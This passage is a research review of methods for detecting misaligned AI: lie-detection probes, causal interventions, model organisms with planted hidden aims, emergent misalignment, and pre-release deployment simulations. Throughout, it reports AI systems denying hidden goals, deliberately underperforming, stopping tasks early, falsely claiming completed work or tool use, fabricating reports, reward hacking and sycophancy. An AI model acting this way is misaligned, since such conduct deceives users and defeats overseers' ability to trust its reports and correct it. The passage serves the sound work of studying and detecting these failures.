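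For Bird Labs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones. Its AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight systems, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at maths.

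A much simpler measure did about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probabilities each system assigned to "No" and "Yes" as answers to the question about truthfulness. Across the eight systems, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Much of what the probe found was therefore available without reading the activations.

The Bird Labs system had learned to behave normally with customers on the free tier, and when one of them asked about the hidden goal, the probe caught only 2% of the system's denials. The researchers suggest that, in that role, the system does not represent itself as having the goal. They explain the maths case similarly, and the AUROC there rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the bad maths. If this is right, a probe for lies can miss a system that reliably does something wrong without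 any internal record of doing it. For example, a purchasing assistant that favoured one supplier out of habit could deny doing so without the probe detecting it.

Earlier probes did much worse on systems of this kind. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities. The detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared) was 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the system to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 for 13 systems that had learned to lie through training. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.50. A separate AI model that read the systems' written reasoning reached 0.82, though partly because the researchers had selected lies that showed up in the reasoning.

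The two papers conflict less than these numbers suggest. Seven of the eight systems in the later study came from the earlier one, and the later probes had more training data and read more of the network. The papers also emphasise different measures. For one of the earlier detectors, balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, but AUROC fell only to 0.75. Its scores still tended to be higher for lies than for honest replies, but the cutoff, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations, no longer separated the two. Cutoffs are easy to get wrong, and Cooney and colleagues found a calibration error in a well-known 2025 study that had reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

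A probe with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate at the low false-alarm rates a company could tolerate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents that falsify things under pressure, a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe read the activations of a second model processing the agent's transcripts, so even a perfect score would not have shown why the agent lied.

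Suppose the purchasing assistant writes 10,000 messages, of which ten are lies. A probe as good as the one for Bird Labs would catch about nine of the lies and also flag about 200 honest messages. The probe could be useful if someone has time to read all the flagged messages, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of a lie.

A probe that does well in tests can also do much worse on other kinds of conversation. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes had a perfect AUROC on conversations like those they were trained on. The best probe scored 0.992 on one new set of conversations, but the best score on another was only 0.706. In the first set, as in the training data, honest and deceptive conversations differed in the instructions given to the system, whereas in the second they differed in what the system said.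 Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, conclude that developers should match probes to particular kinds of deception, because a single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, compared with a potential 0.108 for matched probes. Their advice assumes that developers know which kind of deception to expect.

### Changing internal activity

A probe can succeed by reading activity that only accompanies the cause of a model's answer. Changing the activity and checking whether the answer changes is a stricter test. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used tasks such as asking a small language model whether an item's price falls between two given amounts.

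Suppose a model is asked whether a $7 item costs between $5 and $10. A sensible method would check that 7 is above 5 and below 10, and answer yes only if both are true. To test whether the model does this, the researchers look for the place in its network that holds the result of one check, such as "below the upper price". They run the model on a second question where that check fails, such as a $12 item with the same limits. Then they copy only the activity in that place from the second run into the first. If they have found the right place, the model should now answer no, even though the prompt still gives the price as $7. The researchers repeat this with many pairs of questions and count how often the answer changes as the method predicts.

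A high count shows that the activity affects the model's answer, but the model may still sometimes get its answers in another way. Huang and colleagues used this to predict mistakes on unfamiliar questions. They copied the internal result from a new question into runs on familiar questions that the model had answered correctly. If the copied result led to the expected answers, the model was probably still using its usual method on the new question, and its answer to that question was probably right.

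They tested the prediction by changing details that shouldn't matter. Replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign, for example, reduced the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. An ordinary probe predicted the model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.955 on dollar questions, but only 0.627 on lira questions. The model's own confidence did about as badly on lira (0.631), while the method based on copying fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. That method also did best on eight of the ten changed tasks. This is some of the most direct evidence that knowing a cause helps to predict behaviour outside the tested range.

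To use the method, researchers need a good idea of how the system solves the task, as they have for comparing prices. On an exam covering subjects from law to algebra, they knew little more than that the questions were multiple-choice, and the causal methods predicted mistakes on familiar questions no better than the model's confidence did. Nobody has an account of moral judgement as exact as the one for comparing prices. Huang and colleagues also found that some early steps strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model completed them correctly whether or not it went wrong later. Similarly, the assistant might always recognise a kickback but weigh it wrongly against a savings target.

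Intervention has also worked on hidden aims. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three odd aims in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They found internal features that were much more active when a model expressed its aim. When they suppressed these features as the model wrote, the share of replies showing the aim fell from 100% to zero, so the features helped cause at least the expression of the aim. But the researchers had chosen the aims and knew which prompts would bring them out, and the result leaves open whether success with planted faults carries over to natural ones. On ordinary prompts the aim was absent before and after suppression, so this measure can't show whether the suppression damaged anything else.

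The company could try something similar with the assistant if it had access to the weights. It could copy the activity that represents the size of a gift from a case about a £5,000 holiday into a case about a £5 calendar, and see whether the verdict changes from "accept" to "refuse". Copying the activity that represents a defensive tone should not change the verdict. Repeating both checks while the assistant places orders would show whether its decisions there have the same cause.

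### Does looking inside add anything to asking and watching?

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with 720 small language models. They trained each model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others, with or without output from a tool for looking inside the model.

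When the model had learned to give true explanations of its rule, asking for one worked best, raising the investigator's accuracy from 73% to 82%. The best tool traces how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. It raised accuracy from 75% to about 80% when the model gave no explanation, and to about 79% when the model's explanations were false. Relying on the false explanations reduced accuracy to 73%. Several better-known tools gave no reliable benefit.

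Zhong and colleagues found a plausible reason why some tools didn't help. Those tools mostly picked up what the text was about. Whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in the best tool's scores, but at most 2.3% for the tools that didn't help. For the purchasing assistant, such a tool might report strong activity about gifts whenever an email mentioned a gift, even if the gift didn't affect the order.

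A gain of four or five points is small, and for rules that used four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. The models were small and the rules artificial, so larger systems could give different results. But the test was easier than a real audit in one way, because the prompt listed all ten facts that could be reasons. The tools helped most when there were few example decisions to learn from. With three examples instead of ten, the best tool's advantage was about ten points. This suggests that looking inside the system would be most useful to the company for situations it can seldom observe, such as a large bribe.

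### Comparing AI systems with brains

Another way to look for a shared cause is to compare an AI system's activity with that of a human brain. Many studies have found that a language model's activations can predict brain recordings of people listening to the same words. This does not by itself show that the model and the brain process language in the same way.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied a series of stricter tests, called L-PACT, to such results. In 196 of 414 comparisons, the model's activations predicted the brain recordings better than simple baselines did. But in all 196, at least one tougher control did as well as the activations or better. These controls included the same activations shifted in time and random numbers that vary as smoothly as the real ones. This can happen because speech and brain activity both change gradually, so almost any slowly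 varying series can seem to follow them. One further test examined whether the model reproduced the pattern of relationships between different parts of the brain. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the main tests.

Jia checked whether one set of brain recordings could pass as a model of another, because a test that nothing can pass would be uninformative. In one dataset, recordings from repeated sessions passed the test of relationships on all nine measures. In another, one person's recordings failed to match another's on all nine, so a language model's failure there is weak evidence that it differs from a brain. The language models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 comparisons came from a single dataset. Jia accepts that strict controls can remove some real similarity along with the false. The study gives a good reason to distrust high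 prediction scores, but it doesn't show that language models and brains work differently.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a standard for deciding when a match is close enough. A system would pass if it differed from brains no more than they differ from one another, in both behaviour and internal activity. Some vision systems already come close for a part of the monkey brain that recognises objects, predicting its activity about 90% as well as another monkey's brain does. The best systems fall far short in a frontal region.

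The two papers' methods matter here because a brain-prediction score also measures agreement, and it has the same weaknesses as a score for agreement on verdicts. Neither paper compares brains and AI systems on moral judgement.

### Does the cause have to be human-like?

Feather and colleagues want human-like internals because they want to model the brain, which they call the only universally agreed example of intelligence. One could make a similar argument about trust. People have long experience of how other people behave in new situations, including how they go wrong. If an AI system made judgements by the same process people use, that experience would apply to it. A system that reached the same judgements by a very different process might fail in ways nobody would think to check for.

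The opposite view is that a cause only has to produce good behaviour reliably. People use calculators even though calculators add differently from people. The price-comparison experiments support this view, since Huang and colleagues predicted the model's mistakes from its method without asking whether people compare prices the same way. A human-like cause also doesn't guarantee good conduct, since human buyers take bribes, favour their friends and get tired. By Feather and colleagues' standard, a system can even fail for being better than people, because its behaviour could then be told apart from theirs.

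A cause can be reliable within the tested range and fail outside it. Going right was a reliable way to get the coin only while the coin stayed at the end of the level. To tell whether a cause will be reliable outside the tested range, researchers need to know what it responds to. The intervention experiments can show this for tasks that researchers understand well, but good results within the tested range can't.

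A related disagreement is about what to look for. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope", that lie detectors help to catch bad behaviour alongside other tools, and a "strong hope", that they can establish what a system believes. One argument for focusing on the weak hope is that preventing harm is what ultimately matters, and a system may have a bad aim without being able to report it. The argument for the strong hope is that a single bad action might be a slip, whereas evidence that the system also knew about a harmful aim would suggest that it will try again. Cooney and colleagues think the methods they tested can't fulfil the strong hope. The newer probes improve on those results, but a method that catches 2% of denials when the system is in a different role can't support a confident claim that no hidden aim exists.

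How human-like the cause of agreement must be seems to depend on what sets the standard of good behaviour. Whether an order exceeds the approval limit has a definite answer, so the assistant can use any method that still works when the currency or invoice layout changes. But the only standard for whether a supplier's hospitality has gone too far is what thoughtful people would say. To extend their judgement to a new case, the assistant has to respond to the considerations they would, such as who pays, who knows about it and what the supplier expects in return. It could do that without processing them as a brain does, so the brain comparisons require more similarity than the company needs. A more useful experiment is to change how the assistant internally represents one of these considerations and see whether its decision changes as a careful buyer's would.

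## Do AI systems made misaligned on purpose stand in for naturally misaligned ones?

Suppose the company buys a tool that reads its purchasing assistant's activations and raises an alarm when the assistant is dishonest. To learn how often the tool misses dishonesty, someone has to try it on systems known to be dishonest, much as a laboratory checks a new blood test on patients known to have the disease. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, since a false statement from an AI system might be a mistake rather than a lie.

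A model organism of misalignment is an AI system that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can study the fault or test methods for detecting it. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed building such systems because they saw almost no strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different aim in use. With known cases, researchers could study what causes such a failure and which safety methods detect it or train it away.

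The name "model organism" is slightly misleading. In biology, a model organism is a convenient species to study, such as the laboratory mouse. *On model organisms*, a blog post by an AI safety researcher, points out that an AI system with a planted fault is more like a disease model, such as a strain of mice that develops kidney disease. The SOD1 mouse is also a disease model, and few ALS patients share the cause of its illness. The post describes some of the best-known AI examples as not very representative of natural misalignment, meaning unintended faults that arise in training.

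### How researchers make them

Prompting is the easiest way to make a system misaligned on purpose. The researcher instructs the system to lie or to pursue a hidden aim, and the misalignment disappears when the instruction is removed.

Researchers can also plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five faults planted in a small open model, each of which appears only when the model's instructions suggest little oversight. One version completes between 25% and 60% of a list of tasks and then stops. Another answers a practical question without warning about a danger the user has mentioned. Each faulty version is paired with one trained to give good answers to the same requests, which provides a detector with examples known to lack the fault as well as examples known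 to have it.

In narrow fine-tuning, researchers train a model on one kind of bad behaviour and then look for other kinds that they didn't train.

Hubinger and colleagues ranked demonstrations of misaligned AI by realism. In the least realistic, a system misbehaves because researchers told or trained it to, which shows only that the behaviour is possible. In increasingly realistic ones, the behaviour appears in a setup that makes it likely, then in ordinary training, and finally despite training designed to prevent it. Only the more realistic demonstrations provide much evidence about how likely the behaviour is in a real product.

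Realism matters less for some purposes. *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) describes "worst-case" model organisms, which researchers make as hard to detect or correct as they can. A safety method that works on these should also work on easier, natural cases. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on the artificial cases being harder than the natural ones.

### Emergent misalignment

The most studied case began by accident. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues later produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

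Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, repeated the last three on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked each trained version 168 questions outside its training subject, eight times each, and an AI grader scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training.

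Other studies report much lower rates. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on harmless but odd preferences and tested them with eight questions. Of their coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic tastes and 4.52% after training on a taste for toilet humour and the like. For comparison, the paper cites a rate of 4.01% after training on explicitly misaligned code. The studies used different models, questions and cutoffs, so their rates are not directly comparable. Even within Haseeb and Tahir's study, the same three models gave misaligned answers 39–51% of the time on another set of nine questions.

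Misalignment therefore doesn't seem to require malicious training data. It would help to know how often models misbehave after ordinary fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir found no misaligned answers among 112 from a model trained on good medical advice, though it was asked different questions. By the 3/n rule, its true rate of misaligned answers could still be nearly 3%.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread of harmful behaviour beyond the training examples is partly predictable. Before any harmful training, they compared a model's internal activity when it read the training examples with its activity when it read each of 822 test questions. After training, the model's answers tended to be more harmful on questions that had been closer to the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. That figure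 probably makes single questions look more predictable than they are, because they calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, using whichever layer of the network gave the best result.

The format of the bad advice mattered as well as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote the same advice as computer code, for example turning a false statement that a new exercise routine disqualifies someone from giving blood into a function that returns the wrong answer. Across their models and datasets, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the originals.

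The company could cause emergent misalignment without meaning to, by fine-tuning its assistant on old purchasing records that include orders from buyers who took bribes. Most of those records would be honest, unlike the data in these experiments, so we can't tell from the published rates how much harm a few bad records would do.

### Do systems made in different ways share a cause?

If all emergently misaligned systems became misaligned through the same internal mechanism, a detector that worked on one might work on the rest, perhaps including naturally misaligned ones. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues reported evidence of a shared mechanism. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between misaligned and aligned answers, called a direction, and found that this direction was very similar in models trained on different harmful datasets.

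Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared parts of the network among attention heads, small components that pass information between words in a text. For each of their three models, they copied the output of one head at a time into the original, untrained model and measured how far this moved that model's activity in the misaligned direction. Of the 368 heads they tried, three were among the five with the largest effect for all three models.

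Three random sets of five heads, each drawn from 368, would almost never have a head in common. But all three models started from the same weights, and Haseeb and Tahir cite evidence that quite different tasks often use overlapping components, so the models could share heads without sharing a fault. In a more informative experiment, they next replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output, then did the same with random heads from the same layers.

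| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads clearly contribute to the fault, although the effect is modest for the medical model. The heads are also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir put the output of the three shared heads from one model into another. On average, this output had 59–119% as much effect on the second model's preference for misaligned answers as the output of that model's own heads. These tests used only nine questions.

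Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion by including models trained on code. In one experiment, they trained a model on bad medical advice, and 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misaligned direction from its activity reduced this to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code instead raised it to 15.28%, so treating that direction as universal would have more than tripled the model's rate of misaligned answers.

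The two results are compatible. Haseeb and Tahir's three datasets all consist of advice, and Li and colleagues also found that models trained on advice have similar directions. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the directions from medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes scored 0.80 when the tastes were expressed in ordinary conversation and −0.12 when they were expressed in code. Models trained on similar-looking text seem to share a mechanism, at least if they started from the same weights, but emergently misaligned models don't all share one.

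Misaligned models from different families may share a sign of misalignment more often than they share a cause. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that activation directions from one family distinguished misaligned models in another with 77–90% success on five pairs. But every attempt to use such a direction to correct a model from another family failed at least one control.

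Models instructed to be evil also differ from models trained on harmful data. In the trained models, how harmful an answer was depended on how close the question was to that data. Li and colleagues found no such consistent relationship when they used instructions instead. This is evidence against the popular explanation that narrow training gives a model a generally evil character.

The kind of fault also affects how a system responds to further training. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven versions of consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers when, for example, someone rewords the question. They used 108 model organisms with four kinds of fault. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to get a high score, in 80% of runs. But every method usually made sycophancy worse, reducing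 it in only 12–42% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that the training removes unstable faults and reinforces stable ones. A developer who tested one of these methods only on reward hacking might adopt it and end up with a more sycophantic system.

### How the training recipe changes the result

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the method of planting a fault matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military topics came up. They planted each quirk in seven ways. Because a stronger quirk might be easier to find, they adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

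They then tried to find the quirks with several interpretability tools. One of these, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It identified the quirk 41% of the time on average, but only 11% of the time in models that had acquired the quirk during a normal stage of training instead of in an extra stage at the end. The rate was also low (16%) for models that had learned the quirk by imitating the answers of another model that had it. Shuffling the order of the training examples made little difference, so these gaps are probably not due to chance.

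Szablewski and colleagues suggest that faults planted in the usual way may be easy to find partly because the training text has an unnatural style. Most current tests of interpretability tools use models with faults planted this way, so the tests may be too easy. The tools also did best when they could compare a model with a version that lacked the quirk. Researchers who plant a fault always have such a version, but the company has no fault-free copy of its assistant. The study's main limits are that its models had only about a billion parameters and that a quirk such as a fondness for submarines may not resemble deception internally.

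Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that training should produce the planted behaviour without reducing the original model's abilities or making its reasoning and internal activity look unnatural. All eleven earlier projects they reviewed had reported on the planted behaviour, but only one had fully reported how natural the internal activity was.

To measure this, they gave the original and altered models 10,000 ordinary passages from the web and averaged the difference in their activity over the first few words. They translated that difference into words and counted how many related to the planted behaviour. If a model's activity suggests cakes even while it reads about football, a detector can find the quirk without the model ever showing it, which was a problem with some of the cake models.

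Other models had lost abilities. Two cake models showed their quirk equally often, about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself endlessly in ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues also checked 80 of the models from the *Pando* study, which had found only small benefits from looking inside a system. The original training had taught these models to answer only yes or no, and one produced no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Retraining them with a gentler method restored much of their lost ability. One common interpretability tool tended to improve more on models that regained more ability.

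The two papers reach different conclusions about which way unrealistic training biases the results. In Szablewski's experiments, a more realistic route to the quirk usually made it harder to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the same models and found that one tool could read the quirk more easily in those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Among their own medical models, a planted racial bias was more visible in those that had kept more medical knowledge, but a planted gender bias was less visible in those that had kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, and a model can be realistic in one respect and damaged in another. Nobody can yet apply a simple correction, such as assuming that natural faults are twice as hard to find as planted ones.

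### Face, construct and predictive validity

Face validity is the easiest of the three to achieve, because researchers choose the behaviour and can train the system until it looks right. A system that leaves tasks half finished or hides a risk shows faults that users might really meet, but it won't seem realistic if it can't hold a normal conversation, however well it imitates those faults.

Construct validity is doubtful for most planted faults because somebody trained the system to have them. Hubinger and colleagues raised this problem themselves and recommended producing each fault in many different ways to see which findings hold across all of them. Emergent misalignment has better construct validity because nobody trains the broad misbehaviour directly. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others that found emergent misalignment in models that had learned to exploit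 loopholes during reinforcement learning, which is closer to how a commercial system might go wrong.

A model organism may not have the fault it was built to have. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the system internally takes it to be false, but a model trained to deny something might have learned to produce the denial without believing it to be false. They surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the systems held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One earlier model was meant to secretly assume that its user was a woman, but in unfamiliar situations it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

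To check their own versions, Cooney and colleagues used tasks where the secret would affect the answer without anyone mentioning it. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model that believes the user is a woman should write "allée", with the feminine ending. Their two base models behaved as intended in 60% and 78% of such cases, then denied knowing the user's gender when asked. This is good evidence of a hidden belief, but the method is partly circular because it can confirm a belief only if the belief shows somewhere, such as in a translation or in the model's written reasoning. It could never confirm the aim of a system that concealed it everywhere, which would be the most dangerous kind of system.

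Establishing predictive validity requires testing whether methods that work on model organisms also work on faults that researchers didn't plant. Some of the best evidence comes from Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects. The Qwen3 models, for instance, often refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests or say something false, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the information. Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions on such subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

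Several methods carried over to the censored models. The simplest was to show a censored model its own answer as if another system had written it and ask whether the answer was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Researchers also trained probes on unrelated statements, each shown once after an instruction to be accurate and once after one to be inaccurate. These probes did about as well as the simple question on one of the two models and worse on the other. Training the smaller model on general examples of honesty, none of them about the censored subjects, raised the share of facts it revealed over ten answers from 26% to 73%.

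Other methods failed on the censored models. Earlier researchers had extracted planted secrets by writing the start of the user's next message and letting the model continue it, but here this produced less honest answers than simply asking. A tool that breaks a model's activity down into separate features had helped investigators find a planted aim in an earlier study, but on these models it mostly picked up the words in the text. When asked directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, the smaller model said yes more often after true answers than after false ones.

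These results show that success on planted faults sometimes carries over, but it is hard to predict for which methods. The censorship is still some way from natural misalignment, because the developers trained it in on purpose and anyone can look up the facts. Casademunt and colleagues mention two faults that seem closer to what the company should worry about. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have completed tasks it had not done, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results. A large collection of such cases, with each statement checked against a log of what the system did, would be a better test.

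### What a successful detection is worth

When a detector catches a model organism, researchers learn that a fault produced in that way leaves a trace the detector can pick up, but faults that arise in other ways may not.

A detector that works well on model organisms may be much less informative about natural faults. Suppose it catches 95% of model organisms and wrongly flags 2% of honest systems. If the company thought there was a 10% chance that its assistant was dishonest, a clean result would reduce that to about 0.6%. Now suppose that only half of natural faults leave the same kind of trace as model organisms, and that the detector catches just 10% of the others. It would then catch about 53% of natural faults, and a clean result would reduce the 10% only to about 5%. Tests on model organisms can't show which of these figures is right.

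A detector's failure on a deliberately misaligned system is also hard to interpret. If the system learned to give false answers automatically, without lying, then a lie detector is right not to flag them. Otherwise, failure seems a good reason to reject the detector, since one that misses an obvious planted fault is unlikely to find a subtle natural one.

The company can still use model organisms to choose between detectors. It could make one dishonest version of its assistant by instructing it to favour a supplier, another by fine-tuning it on corrupt purchasing records, and a third by rewarding it for savings until it learned to falsify them. Each would need an honest counterpart trained on similar material. If the company sets each detector's cutoff using the first two pairs and tests the detector on the third, it will at least learn whether the detector can catch dishonesty produced by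 a method that wasn't used to set the cutoff.

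## Do alignment tests predict what AI systems do in use?

To measure how well an alignment evaluation predicts a system's behaviour in use, someone has to record a forecast before release and compare it with how often the system misbehaves afterwards. OpenAI has done this for several versions of ChatGPT.

### Replaying old conversations

In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method they call deployment simulation:

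1. They take a random sample of conversations that people had with the previous model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model, which is not yet on sale, writes the next reply.
3. An AI grader checks the replies for 20 known faults, such as hateful content or lying about having used a tool. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast for that fault.
4. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

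The company would be doing something similar if it had its purchasing assistant work through last year's orders.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts in advance. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, they revised these forecasts because they had made the simulation more realistic. For the earlier releases, they worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast.

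Across 60 forecasts (20 faults in each of three releases), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 like a rise from 10 to 100. The median error was 1.5-fold, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). With an error of that size, a fault that really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would have a forecast of about 15 or 7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

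| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. It was 21 times as common as forecast. The simulation suggested that it would become rarer, but it tripled.

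The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are much more common than others in every version of a model. Models invent facts far more often than they produce extremist content, for example. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have predicted its faults almost as well as the simulation did. Based on the published rates for the 20 faults, that assumption gives a correlation of about 0.87, against 0.88 for the simulation, and both had a median error of about a factor of 1.5. On the scoring rule that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, the simulation did not beat this naive forecast overall. It had seemed slightly ahead until they found mistakes in their data, including a wrongly copied rate that had favoured their method.

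But a developer who relies on a forecast of no change gets no warning that a new model will be worse. For nine kinds of forbidden content, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with an ordinary test that OpenAI uses in its release decisions, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of such content rose or fell by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

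In three of the ordinary test's six misses, neither the old model nor the new one had failed on any of the prompts, so the test gave no direction. That is a real weakness. But in the other ten cases, the ordinary test was right seven times and the method it was compared with nine times, a difference that could easily be luck. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers made their forecasts blind.

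To find out where the errors came from, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any large difference had to come from the replay itself, such as web tools that didn't work as they do in ChatGPT. These replay problems caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Engineers can probably fix much of this, but it shows that differences in the software around a model can make a test's rates badly wrong, even when the model and the conversation are the same as in real use.

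The forecasts can also look accurate because the same AI grader produced both the predicted rates and the rates measured in use. If it misses half of all lies, the true rate is twice as high as both figures. The grader relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some faults, and future models may learn to make that reasoning less revealing. The main study also left out business accounts and systems that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so it didn't cover anything like the purchasing assistant.

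Agents are harder to replay because each step depends on what their tools return, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They replayed about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff and asked an AI judge which of two continuations was real. At first the judge mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in the replay were also close to its real ones. GPT-5.4 had done the original tasks too, so this comparison checks the replay but does not test a forecast.

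For agents that work on long tasks, OpenAI built tests from failures it had seen in real use and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely after release. But it had also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that can pause a session, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the tests predicted.

### Public conversations as a substitute

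Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share their chats in return for free use of older models. Five recent OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply for about 100,000 of these conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll compared how often 19 faults appeared in the new replies and in private ChatGPT data.

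The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. For a forecast of 10 faults per 100,000 replies, the real figure is probably between 1 and 110. This is enough to distinguish very common faults from very rare ones, but often not enough to choose between two models. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would have more of a given fault, where guessing would give 50%.

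The forecasts were much worse for six faults in agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The average error for these was about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that difference, since nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of eleven. But larger errors on these faults are also to be expected with WildChat, which consists mostly of short chats without tools. Two thirds of the sampled chats had at most two messages from the user. The company would also care most about faults like these in a purchasing assistant.

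Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several developers, and compared the result with a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failings such as making things up. A less cautious explanation is that everyday chats reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Neither ranking was checked against how the other developers' models behave in use, so the agreement could reflect a weakness that both tests share.

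### Rare faults and new kinds of use

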